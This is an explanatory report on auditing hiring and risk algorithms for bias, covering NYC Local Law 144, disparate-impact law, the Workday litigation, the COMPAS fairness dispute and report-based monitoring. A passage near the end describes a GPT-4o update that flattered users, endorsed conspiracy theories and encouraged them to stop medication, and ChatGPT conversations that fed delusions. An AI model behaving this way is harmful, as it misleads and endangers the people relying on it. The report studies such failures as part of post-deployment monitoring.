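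The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If some people are worse at most of the jobs they apply for, many employers will reject them even if each employer decides independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this affects their finding about systemic rejection. The lack of a measure doesn't affect the adverse-impact results, because the adverse-impact test compares selection rates regardless of quality.

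They could, however, check whether every model would reject the same person. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of them. The researchers then simulated people applying at random to a realistic range of jobs, namely those that shared applicants with the jobs they had actually applied for. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

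Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people out of work, because the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. If two companies take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, one candidate gets no job whether the companies' rankings are identical or different. When the rankings are identical, that is the candidate in last place. If the rankings are random, each candidate's risk is one in three in both cases.

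This is a good argument about jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues measured recommendations, whose number isn't fixed. pymetrics could recommend everyone who scored above 0.5. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a recommendation is worth little to someone who doesn't get hired. The pymetrics records can't settle this because they contain the software's output but not who got a job. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that shared algorithms may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking. The pymetrics study was possible partly because one company held the records for 156 employers.

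### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools audited for bias every year. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Employers must post a summary of each audit online, including the impact ratios, and tell candidates about the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021 but twice delayed its start.

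For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios as above. For the many tools that only give a score, Gerchick and colleagues explain, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison may have little to do with how the employer uses the tool. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

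No ratio counts as a violation of Local Law 144. Employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports.

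The city's rules also let a vendor combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the official example appears to merge different positions as well. If an auditor had combined the pymetrics data this way, the lowest ratio among the four main racial groups would have been 0.90, and the audit would have missed all 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about low-wage work.

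These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human decision. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how much influence they say it has. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't determine whether it needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

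Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in employers' published audits were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry had told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer removed a report in which two groups had ratios below 0.8, though nobody outside the company knows why.

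Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because anyone who sues them for discrimination could use the published ratios as evidence. A lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine for ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. The published audits are therefore probably skewed toward favourable results, and they can't establish how fair the city's hiring tools are overall. The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

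Gerchick and colleagues later searched for longer and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. Many reports also lacked some data on race and sex, which could have hidden further violations of the four-fifths rule.

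### Enforcement and current status

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm says the criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

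Local Law 144 was still in force in late November 2026, and the department now has more capacity to enforce it. In September it announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). It also warned companies in a policy statement that autumn about algorithms that harm workers. Its largest recent settlement, however, was with DoorDash, for $131.5 million over delivery workers' pay.

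The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". This is the executive branch's position, not a court ruling. In October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the instructions for identifying adverse impact.

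Auditors could still calculate the ratio and *z* without the guidelines, as long as someone keeps the records. The EEOC plans a separate proposal to end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements, which cover data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. That proposal and another, to stop collecting employers' annual workforce reports, could together remove the main federal requirement to gather demographic data about applicants, though some state and local requirements would remain.

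## What does a measured disparity prove?

Bommasani and colleagues found 82 positions where pymetrics' models showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They couldn't tell what caused it, or whether the applicants the models preferred would have done the jobs better. A disparity is only a difference between selection rates. It may be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for it, and nobody can remove it without finding its cause. American courts consider these questions in a fixed order.

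### The order of proof

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the plaintiffs must first show a significant disparity, identify the specific employment practice they object to, and show that the practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its purpose.

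Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men, so the employer has to justify it. A furniture removal company might be able to do so, but a call centre would not. If the removal company could do the same work with a cheap trolley, a woman it turned away could propose the trolley as an alternative to the rule.

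An outcome audit supplies the disparity. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that this step is possible even when the model is a complete black box. (This is Yunsieg Kim, not the Kim who defended auditing in 2017.) They add that software makes the challenged practice easier to identify. An algorithm applies one set of criteria to everyone, whereas in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had made the disputed decisions at their own discretion.

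At the next step, the employer has to explain why it needs these particular features, weighted in this way. Kim and Eisler also think a company that can't interpret its own model will struggle to do that.

Employers have long defended tests with validation studies, which compare applicants' scores with their later job performance. Like measuring a disparity, running such a study doesn't require understanding how the model works. If high scorers turn out to be better workers, an employer might be able to justify using a model that nobody can interpret, despite the disparity.

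Knowledge of the model matters most when someone has to find an alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, there are probably other models that perform equally well with less discriminatory effect. It bases this on "model multiplicity", the observation that many models can do the same prediction task about equally well.

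Suppose the hypothetical tool that recommended 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants penalises gaps in employment. Without the penalty, it would recommend 59% and 54%, raising the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.92, and the people it recommended would do the job at least as well. Comparing the two versions requires only their outputs and some performance records, but building the second requires the training data, the list of inputs and the ability to retrain the model, none of which black-box access provides.

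Even an employer who has found the better version may hesitate to use it. Kim and Eisler warn that correcting a disparity can require a redesign that takes race into account, and the Supreme Court has become more hostile to that. They cite its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and its 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting-rights case.

The rules for age are easier on employers. Under the federal age-discrimination statute, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative exists. This matters to Mobley because his nationwide group consists of applicants aged forty or over.

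### Did the software cause the gap?

The plaintiffs in Mobley's case have asked the court to let them sue on behalf of a much larger class. Their experts report that Workday's customers rejected Black applicants at rates more than 18 standard deviations from those expected without a disparity, and women at rates more than 15 standard deviations away, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

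If those figures are right, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But a count of standard deviations, like *z*, doesn't show how large the gap is or what caused it.

Workday attacked the case on this point in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. It says employers' own recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs describe in their declarations the same rejections and silences both at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear them on 9 March 2027.

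The comparison between employers uses outcomes to test causation, but the test is weak in this form because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. The declarations also can't show whether the gap between groups was wider at employers that had the software turned on.

A better test would compare employers that switched the feature on at known dates with employers that never used it. Suppose the gap in selection rates grew from 5 to 11 percentage points in the first group and from 5 to 6 points in the second over the same period. The feature would then account for about 5 points of the increase. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes this method, called difference-in-differences, and warns that it goes wrong if something else changed at the same time. An employer might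 have hired a new head of recruitment in the month it bought the software. The method requires dates and selection records but no access to the model.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin held that whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over forty is a common question, one that could be answered for all members together. This was so even if some employers gave the system's recommendations more weight than others did. The members had allegedly all had to compete "on unequal footing". But she applied a lenient standard that required only substantial allegations, and the only consequence was a notice inviting people to join the case.

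More than 15,000 people have since joined the case. Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. This kind of gap in the evidence can end a case early. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two other recent hiring cases involving allegations about AI in which the employer won without the court deciding whether the employer had used AI.

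### Comparing success rates

Selection rates also don't show whether the rejected applicants were as good as the accepted ones. The *outcome test* tries to avoid this problem by looking at how accepted applicants turned out. If a bank demands more of women than of men, the women who get loans should default less often. An auditor needs to know only each borrower's sex and whether they repaid, not their income, credit history or anything else the bank considered.

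The inference is wrong because the test compares averages over everyone the bank accepted, whereas discrimination in the bank's lending standard shows up among people who were only just accepted or rejected. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) use police searches to show how the outcome test can mislead. Suppose drivers in one group have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, drivers in another have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which drivers are which. The officers search anyone whose chance is above 10%. They find contraband on 75% of the drivers they search in the first group and on 50% in the second. The outcome test, which compares these rates, would suggest that they search the second group on weaker suspicion, even though they applied the same threshold to both groups.

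The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose half the drivers in group A have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and the other half have an 80% chance. In group B, half have a 20% chance and half have a 50% chance. Officers search every driver in group A, but only the drivers with a 50% chance in group B. Both hit rates are 50%, so the test finds no discrimination, even though officers search drivers with a 20% chance only if they are in group A.

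An auditor who has the risk scores as well as the decisions can run a stronger test. If the bank applies the same standard to everyone, and its scores mean the same thing for each group, then men and women with nearly the same predicted risk should default at nearly the same rate. The auditor can check this for all borrowers or only for those close to the cut-off.

Outsiders usually see who got a loan but not the scores behind the decisions. They can use a *threshold test*, which estimates the standard applied to each group from other information about the applicants, but the result depends on assumptions about how risk is distributed. The scores would show whether the standards differ, and because they are outputs, an auditor can use them without access to the model's internals.

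*Fairness and Machine Learning* argues that even a crude comparison of success rates has some use. A gap that has nothing to do with the bank's standard can still prompt an auditor to ask why so many people in one group are far from the cut-off. The reason may be something unfair that happened long before they applied.

### When fair measures conflict

Two careful auditors with full data on outcomes can still disagree about whether a system is fair. The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants and checked public records to see who had been charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

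| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black defendants, since those who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups: around six in ten of the people who got it reoffended. Both were right about the numbers. (The records count new charges, which may themselves be biased as a measure of new crimes.)

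Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the two claims are connected. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *m* the share of those reoffenders whom the tool misses, and *v* the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct. Out of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − *m*) of them. For each correct label there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate *f*:

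*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and the same *m* but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool's higher-risk labels are correct 60% of the time in both groups, and it misses 35% of reoffenders in both. With Broward County's reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, it would wrongly label 45% of the Black defendants who don't reoffend and 28% of the white ones, a gap of 17 points.

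Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores instead of labels. They considered three conditions: a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

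Neither result depends on how the tool works, so publishing the COMPAS formula would not have resolved the dispute. Replacing it with a larger model wouldn't have either, unless that model made no mistakes. Somebody has to choose which error matters more. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false-positive rate, while a judge reading the score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. *Fairness and Machine Learning* therefore argues that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing a test does not certify a system as fair.

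### The legal contest since 2025

American employment law measures disparity by comparing groups' selection rates and lets employers justify a gap. The Trump administration is now trying to remove liability for unjustified gaps, known as disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 aims to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

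In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations, which applied to organisations that receive its funding. It took no public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate*, a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that opposes the change. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, followed in August 2026, according to the headline of Appel (2026), *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

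The Office of Legal Counsel made the fullest argument in its June 2026 opinion, objecting that the EEOC's guidelines contemplate "liability based on disparate effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent" (quoted in Mealey's, *Justice Department Says EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are ‘Unconstitutional’*, 2026). The office argued that an employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal numbers will start hiring by race to equalise them, which is itself discrimination.

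The office would still accept unequal effects as evidence. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the office's view that employers should be liable only when the effects create "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". Under that standard, a diploma requirement that excludes most Black applicants and has no connection to the job could still be unlawful, because it looks like a pretext.

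The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion doesn't bind courts, but another firm, Crowell & Moring, expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court anyway. The opinion may also discourage auditing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that it complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring for unintentional bias. That testing is important because rules about a system's outputs are the most common legal method of addressing bias in AI, according to *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey.

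Several states, by contrast, have defended disparate-impact liability. New York amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to confirm that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of intent. In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact liability is constitutional. They agree with the Office of Legal Counsel that such liability can expose disguised intent, but they also want it to remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. Their guidance creates no new obligations and, like the federal opinion, does not bind courts.

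Private lawsuits like Mobley's don't depend on either. In March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. In June she refused to dismiss the claims under California law, Law360 reports. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association magazine, points out that a later administration could also resume enforcement and act on what employers are doing now.

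Intent is harder to infer from a disparity when the decision comes from software. A manager who invents a pointless requirement may well have a motive, so a court can reasonably infer one from the requirement's effect. But a company that buys a screening model may have no idea what the model responds to, so a gap in its recommendations is poor evidence of what anyone at the company wanted. If the Supreme Court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading and Congress did nothing, many of the disparities that outcome audits find might fall outside federal law.

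### Should employers have to explain their algorithms?

VerBruggen (2026), who supports the new reading, tries to fill this gap in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute. He proposes a separate rule for algorithms. He doesn't think a disparity should be enough to make an employer defend itself. He argues that gaps between groups in academic and physical performance are so common that almost any employer with a useful test faces the threat of a long court case.

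Under his rule, someone challenging an algorithm would have to show either that it relies on factors with no reasonable relationship to the job or that it turns a job-related factor into a proxy for a protected characteristic. A correlation between the factor and race would not be enough. His example is an algorithm that gives oddly low scores to degrees from historically Black colleges, compared with degrees from other colleges of similar quality and selectivity. The employer could answer with a reasonable explanation, perhaps that those colleges teach an important subject badly.

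To make such claims possible, employers would have to use systems they can explain. They would tell applicants and courts which traits the system measured, why those traits matter for the job, what information it used and what scores it gave. The underlying calculations could be of any complexity. VerBruggen admits that this would sacrifice some accuracy and efficiency. He would give some protection from liability to employers who audit their systems in advance.

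Under his proposal, an employer could learn that the system marks down certain colleges and so know what to change, which it couldn't learn from an impact ratio of 0.7. He also objects that some tests for bias are mutually exclusive, and the COMPAS results support him. A plaintiff free to pick any measure could nearly always find one that a system fails. But this is a reason to choose the measure in advance, as the selection-rate test does, rather than to ignore outcomes.

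Part of his own rule is a test of outputs. To find out whether a system undervalues degrees from historically Black colleges, an auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the college. The auditor needs black-box access but no explanation of how the system works, though an explanation helps in choosing which details of the CV to vary.

The pymetrics records are a harder case for VerBruggen because they show adverse impact but not its cause. Under current law, a rejected applicant with that evidence could try to make the employer show that the model predicts job performance. His rule would instead require the applicant to identify the trait that the model had turned into a proxy for race, and the applicant would lose if the required explanation didn't reveal it.

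Defenders of effects-based liability think this puts the burden on the wrong side. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that secrecy and complexity can make it nearly impossible to discover when an algorithm treats people differently because of who they are, so the law must be able to start from effects. Kim and Eisler, writing a month before VerBruggen, would also get explanations out of employers, but by having an employer lose the case if it can't justify an opaque model, which gives it a reason to buy one it understands.

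They also dispute that the doctrine works against merit. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's War on DEI Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination* calls it "meritocracy properly realized" and gives the example of minimum height and weight rules for police officers, firefighters and prison guards, which the Justice Department overturned because they excluded women disproportionately and were not necessary for the work. An algorithm that scored height might well pass VerBruggen's test, because height is plausibly related to restraining a prisoner and the algorithm would measure it accurately. Only a comparison with job performance would show that the requirement was unnecessary.

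An explanation may also be untrue. Kim and Eisler cite AI researchers who describe the written reasoning of advanced models as an incomplete representation of how they reach an answer. A vendor could supply a fluent account that left out the cause of the gap. VerBruggen's demand for separate scores on named traits is a better safeguard than a written account, because an auditor can compare those scores with outcomes, for example by checking whether a reliability score predicts who turns up for work.

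Not all supporters of civil-rights enforcement share Kim and Eisler's confidence in existing law, either. Banks, Charles and Overton (2026), in the same journal, argue that current doctrine is poorly equipped for the ways AI may reinforce inequality. Kim and Eisler concede that few plaintiffs have won, which they attribute to missing data. Applicants often don't know that software was involved. Kim and Eisler want employers to report results by protected group, regulators to have a right to obtain aggregate results, and testers to have standing to sue after submitting invented applications.

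Explanations and outcome data could be used together, and some states are trying versions of both. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reports that Colorado will require employers to give people a plain-language explanation within 30 days when an automated system contributes to a decision against them. The law takes effect in January 2027, but a federal court has suspended its enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. Connecticut now lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing, though using an automated tool is no defence there.

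## How do reports from affected people become evidence?

The audits described so far depend on records that companies seldom share. Derek Mobley could point only to his own rejections, and one person's rejections are weak evidence of discrimination because fair systems reject people too.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a tool rejects 50% of applicants over forty, the same as everyone else, or that it rejects 60%. Learning that it rejected one applicant over forty should raise their probability that the tool is unfair from 50% to only about 55%. If it rejects 60 out of 100 such applicants, the probability rises to about 88%. If it rejects 600 out of 1,000, there is hardly any doubt left.

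But that calculation also counts the people who got through. Complaints come mostly from people with bad results, so even a large number of complaints doesn't show how many people had good results. Whoever collects the complaints needs other data to compare them with.

### Comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the population

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. They assume that the administrator of the reporting database knows the make-up of that wider population, such as everyone who applied to a bank for a loan. The administrator needs no information about individuals who didn't report.

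If women make up 30% of the applicants and 60% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 2. The system may harm women more often, or women may be more likely to report a harm. The two explanations multiply:

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the whole population's rate. *Relative reporting* is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the same number for the whole population. The equation follows because the number of reports per person is the rate of harm times the number of reports per case of harm.

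The administrator can't determine relative reporting from the reports alone, so they have to assume an upper limit for it, *b*. If a test shows that a group is overrepresented by a factor of at least β, the group's relative risk is at least β/*b*. In an example from Dai and colleagues, no group has more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, and one group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so it experiences harm at least 40% more often than average.

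If the limit *b* is right, it prevents the administrator from mistaking a group's readiness to complain for a high rate of harm, but it doesn't prevent the opposite mistake. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, including 1,000 from group G, and wrongly refuses 500 of them, including 90 from G. The rates of harm are 5% overall and 9% in G, so G's relative risk is 1.8. Applicants file 100 reports, one for every five wrongful refusals.

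| Reporting in group G | Reports from G, out of 100 | G's share of applicants | Overrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report per 5 wrongful refusals (average) | 18 | 10% | 1.8 |
| One report per 10 wrongful refusals (half the average) | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

In the second row, Group G seems to do slightly better than average, although the lender wrongly refuses its members nearly twice as often as applicants in general. Collecting more reports wouldn't reveal the harm, because it would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. With a threshold of 1.75, the test could flag a group that reports at half the average rate only if its relative risk were above 3.5. People may not report harm because they haven't heard of the database, reporting takes too much effort, or they don't know that the system harmed them.

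Some reports are also mistaken. Dai and colleagues therefore derive a second result, which gives a group's actual rate of harm. Let *T* be the rate at which harmed members of the group report and *F* the rate at which unharmed members report, both as multiples of the whole population's average reporting rate. If *T* is greater than *F*, and the group is overrepresented by at least β, then

rate of harm in the group ≥ (β − *F*)/(*T* − *F*)

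With β = 1.5, *F* = 1 and *T* = 2, at least half the group has experienced the harm. If nobody in the group had experienced it, the group's overrepresentation would equal *F*.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tested the method on real reports from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. Patients report to it voluntarily, while manufacturers and health workers have to report certain events. The researchers selected COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and ran the test on them in the order they arrived. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. They assumed that no group's rate of mistaken reports was more than twice the average reporting rate, so if a group was overrepresented by a factor of more than 2, that would imply some of its cases were real.

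The analysis used sequential tests, which an administrator can check after every report without raising the overall rate of false alarms (here set at 10%). The preferred version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With a stricter threshold of 3, it needed 80 reports for the men and 302 for the boys. Doctors first described individual cases, and studies of pooled reports later confirmed that young men were the worst affected. A sequential test might have identified them sooner and with less data.

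The researchers knew from hindsight to look for myocarditis, but they suggest that the doctors' early case studies could have prompted the same search at the time. They had no figures for vaccination by age and sex together, so they estimated each group's share by multiplying the shares for its age group and its sex. They also didn't subtract the cases that would have occurred without a vaccine. The test could therefore show which groups were overrepresented but not, by itself, that the vaccine was the cause.

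Their second experiment used real mortgage decisions and simulated reports. The journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner had found racial gaps in American mortgage approvals in 2019 that remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used the data for three of the largest lenders and defined the harm as refusing an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, then simulated three patterns of reporting. In one, 90% of refused applicants with healthy ratios reported, but only 10% of those with the worst ratios did.

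The table shows how many reports their preferred test needed before it raised an alarm, and the true relative risk of the first group it flagged. The figures are averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports | Threshold 1.2: reports needed | Relative risk | Threshold 1.8: reports needed | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people with healthy ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
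| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mainly people with poor ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.)

On average, the groups the test flagged had a much higher rate of harm, even when people with poor ratios did most of the reporting. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many reports. A faster, approximate version of the test was less reliable. With a threshold of 1.6 and reports mainly from people with poor ratios, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

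The results were better than the theory guaranteed. Using a threshold of 1.8 to detect relative risks of 1.2 or more assumes that *b* is no higher than 1.5, but its true maximum across the groups was higher. It was 2.3 when everyone who was refused sent a report, and 2.7 when people with poor ratios did most of the reporting.

But the simulation didn't test the most worrying kind of underreporting, in which one group distrusts the database and stays away, as in the example of group G. A person's chance of reporting depended only on their finances, so two applicants with the same ratio were equally likely to report, whatever their race, sex or age.

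### Getting someone to act on the reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general design for monitoring AI systems after release. People report their experiences with a particular system, and an administrator pools the reports over time and acts on certain results. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

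What happens to reports depends largely on who collects them. A company that collects reports about its own chatbot can withdraw a faulty version, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside charity can't change the chatbot and has little information beyond the reports, but it can go to the press or to court. An organisation that buys an AI tool has less control over it than the developer but more than a charity. One hospital system analysed clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments, and found types of error that might affect patients' safety. It could pass such findings to the developer and warn its own staff.

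Two American databases show the difference that pooling reports makes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies, which have to respond to each one. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from studying them together. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) instead pools reports to find patterns. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered several that way.

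Social media can pool reports without anyone planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The 2026 paper suggests that likes and reposts helped by showing how many people had the same problem. At around the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, but no comparable response followed. The paper suggests that individual stories may have put less pressure on the company, though it acknowledges that the problem was also harder to fix. Reports of a fault are unlikely to spread if it affects few people or makes a dull post.

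Projects that deliberately collect reports have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported videos, and people in non-English-speaking countries reported regrets at a higher rate. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything because of the findings. FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, has helped drivers organise and has influenced legislation. Projects run by outsiders tend to rely on grants, and some have closed.

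People can also flood an open reporting database with false complaints, as they do when they "review-bomb" a film or restaurant. The formula for overrepresentation can't distinguish such a campaign from a real increase in harm.

### What ordinary users notice

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues examined cases in which people noticed a problem while using a system and began to investigate it. They found 15 cases through news and social media searches and studied four in detail. Successful and well-publicised complaints were easier to find this way, so the collection can't show how often users' suspicions are right.

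In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatic preview cropped out the colleague. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Another user put photographs of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, so a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

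Twitter had tested its automatic cropping software for bias before using it, but missed the problem that users later found. The users had no access to the model, but they changed one feature at a time, as researchers do when they send out matched CVs. They tested only the images they thought of trying, so they couldn't measure how often the problem occurred in ordinary use. Twitter responded by promising to rely less on automatic cropping and to give users more control.

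A similar complaint in January 2019, after the software cropped the heads off two women but not two men, had attracted few participants and had little effect. Shen and colleagues could not confidently explain the difference, but they mention the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020 as one possibility.

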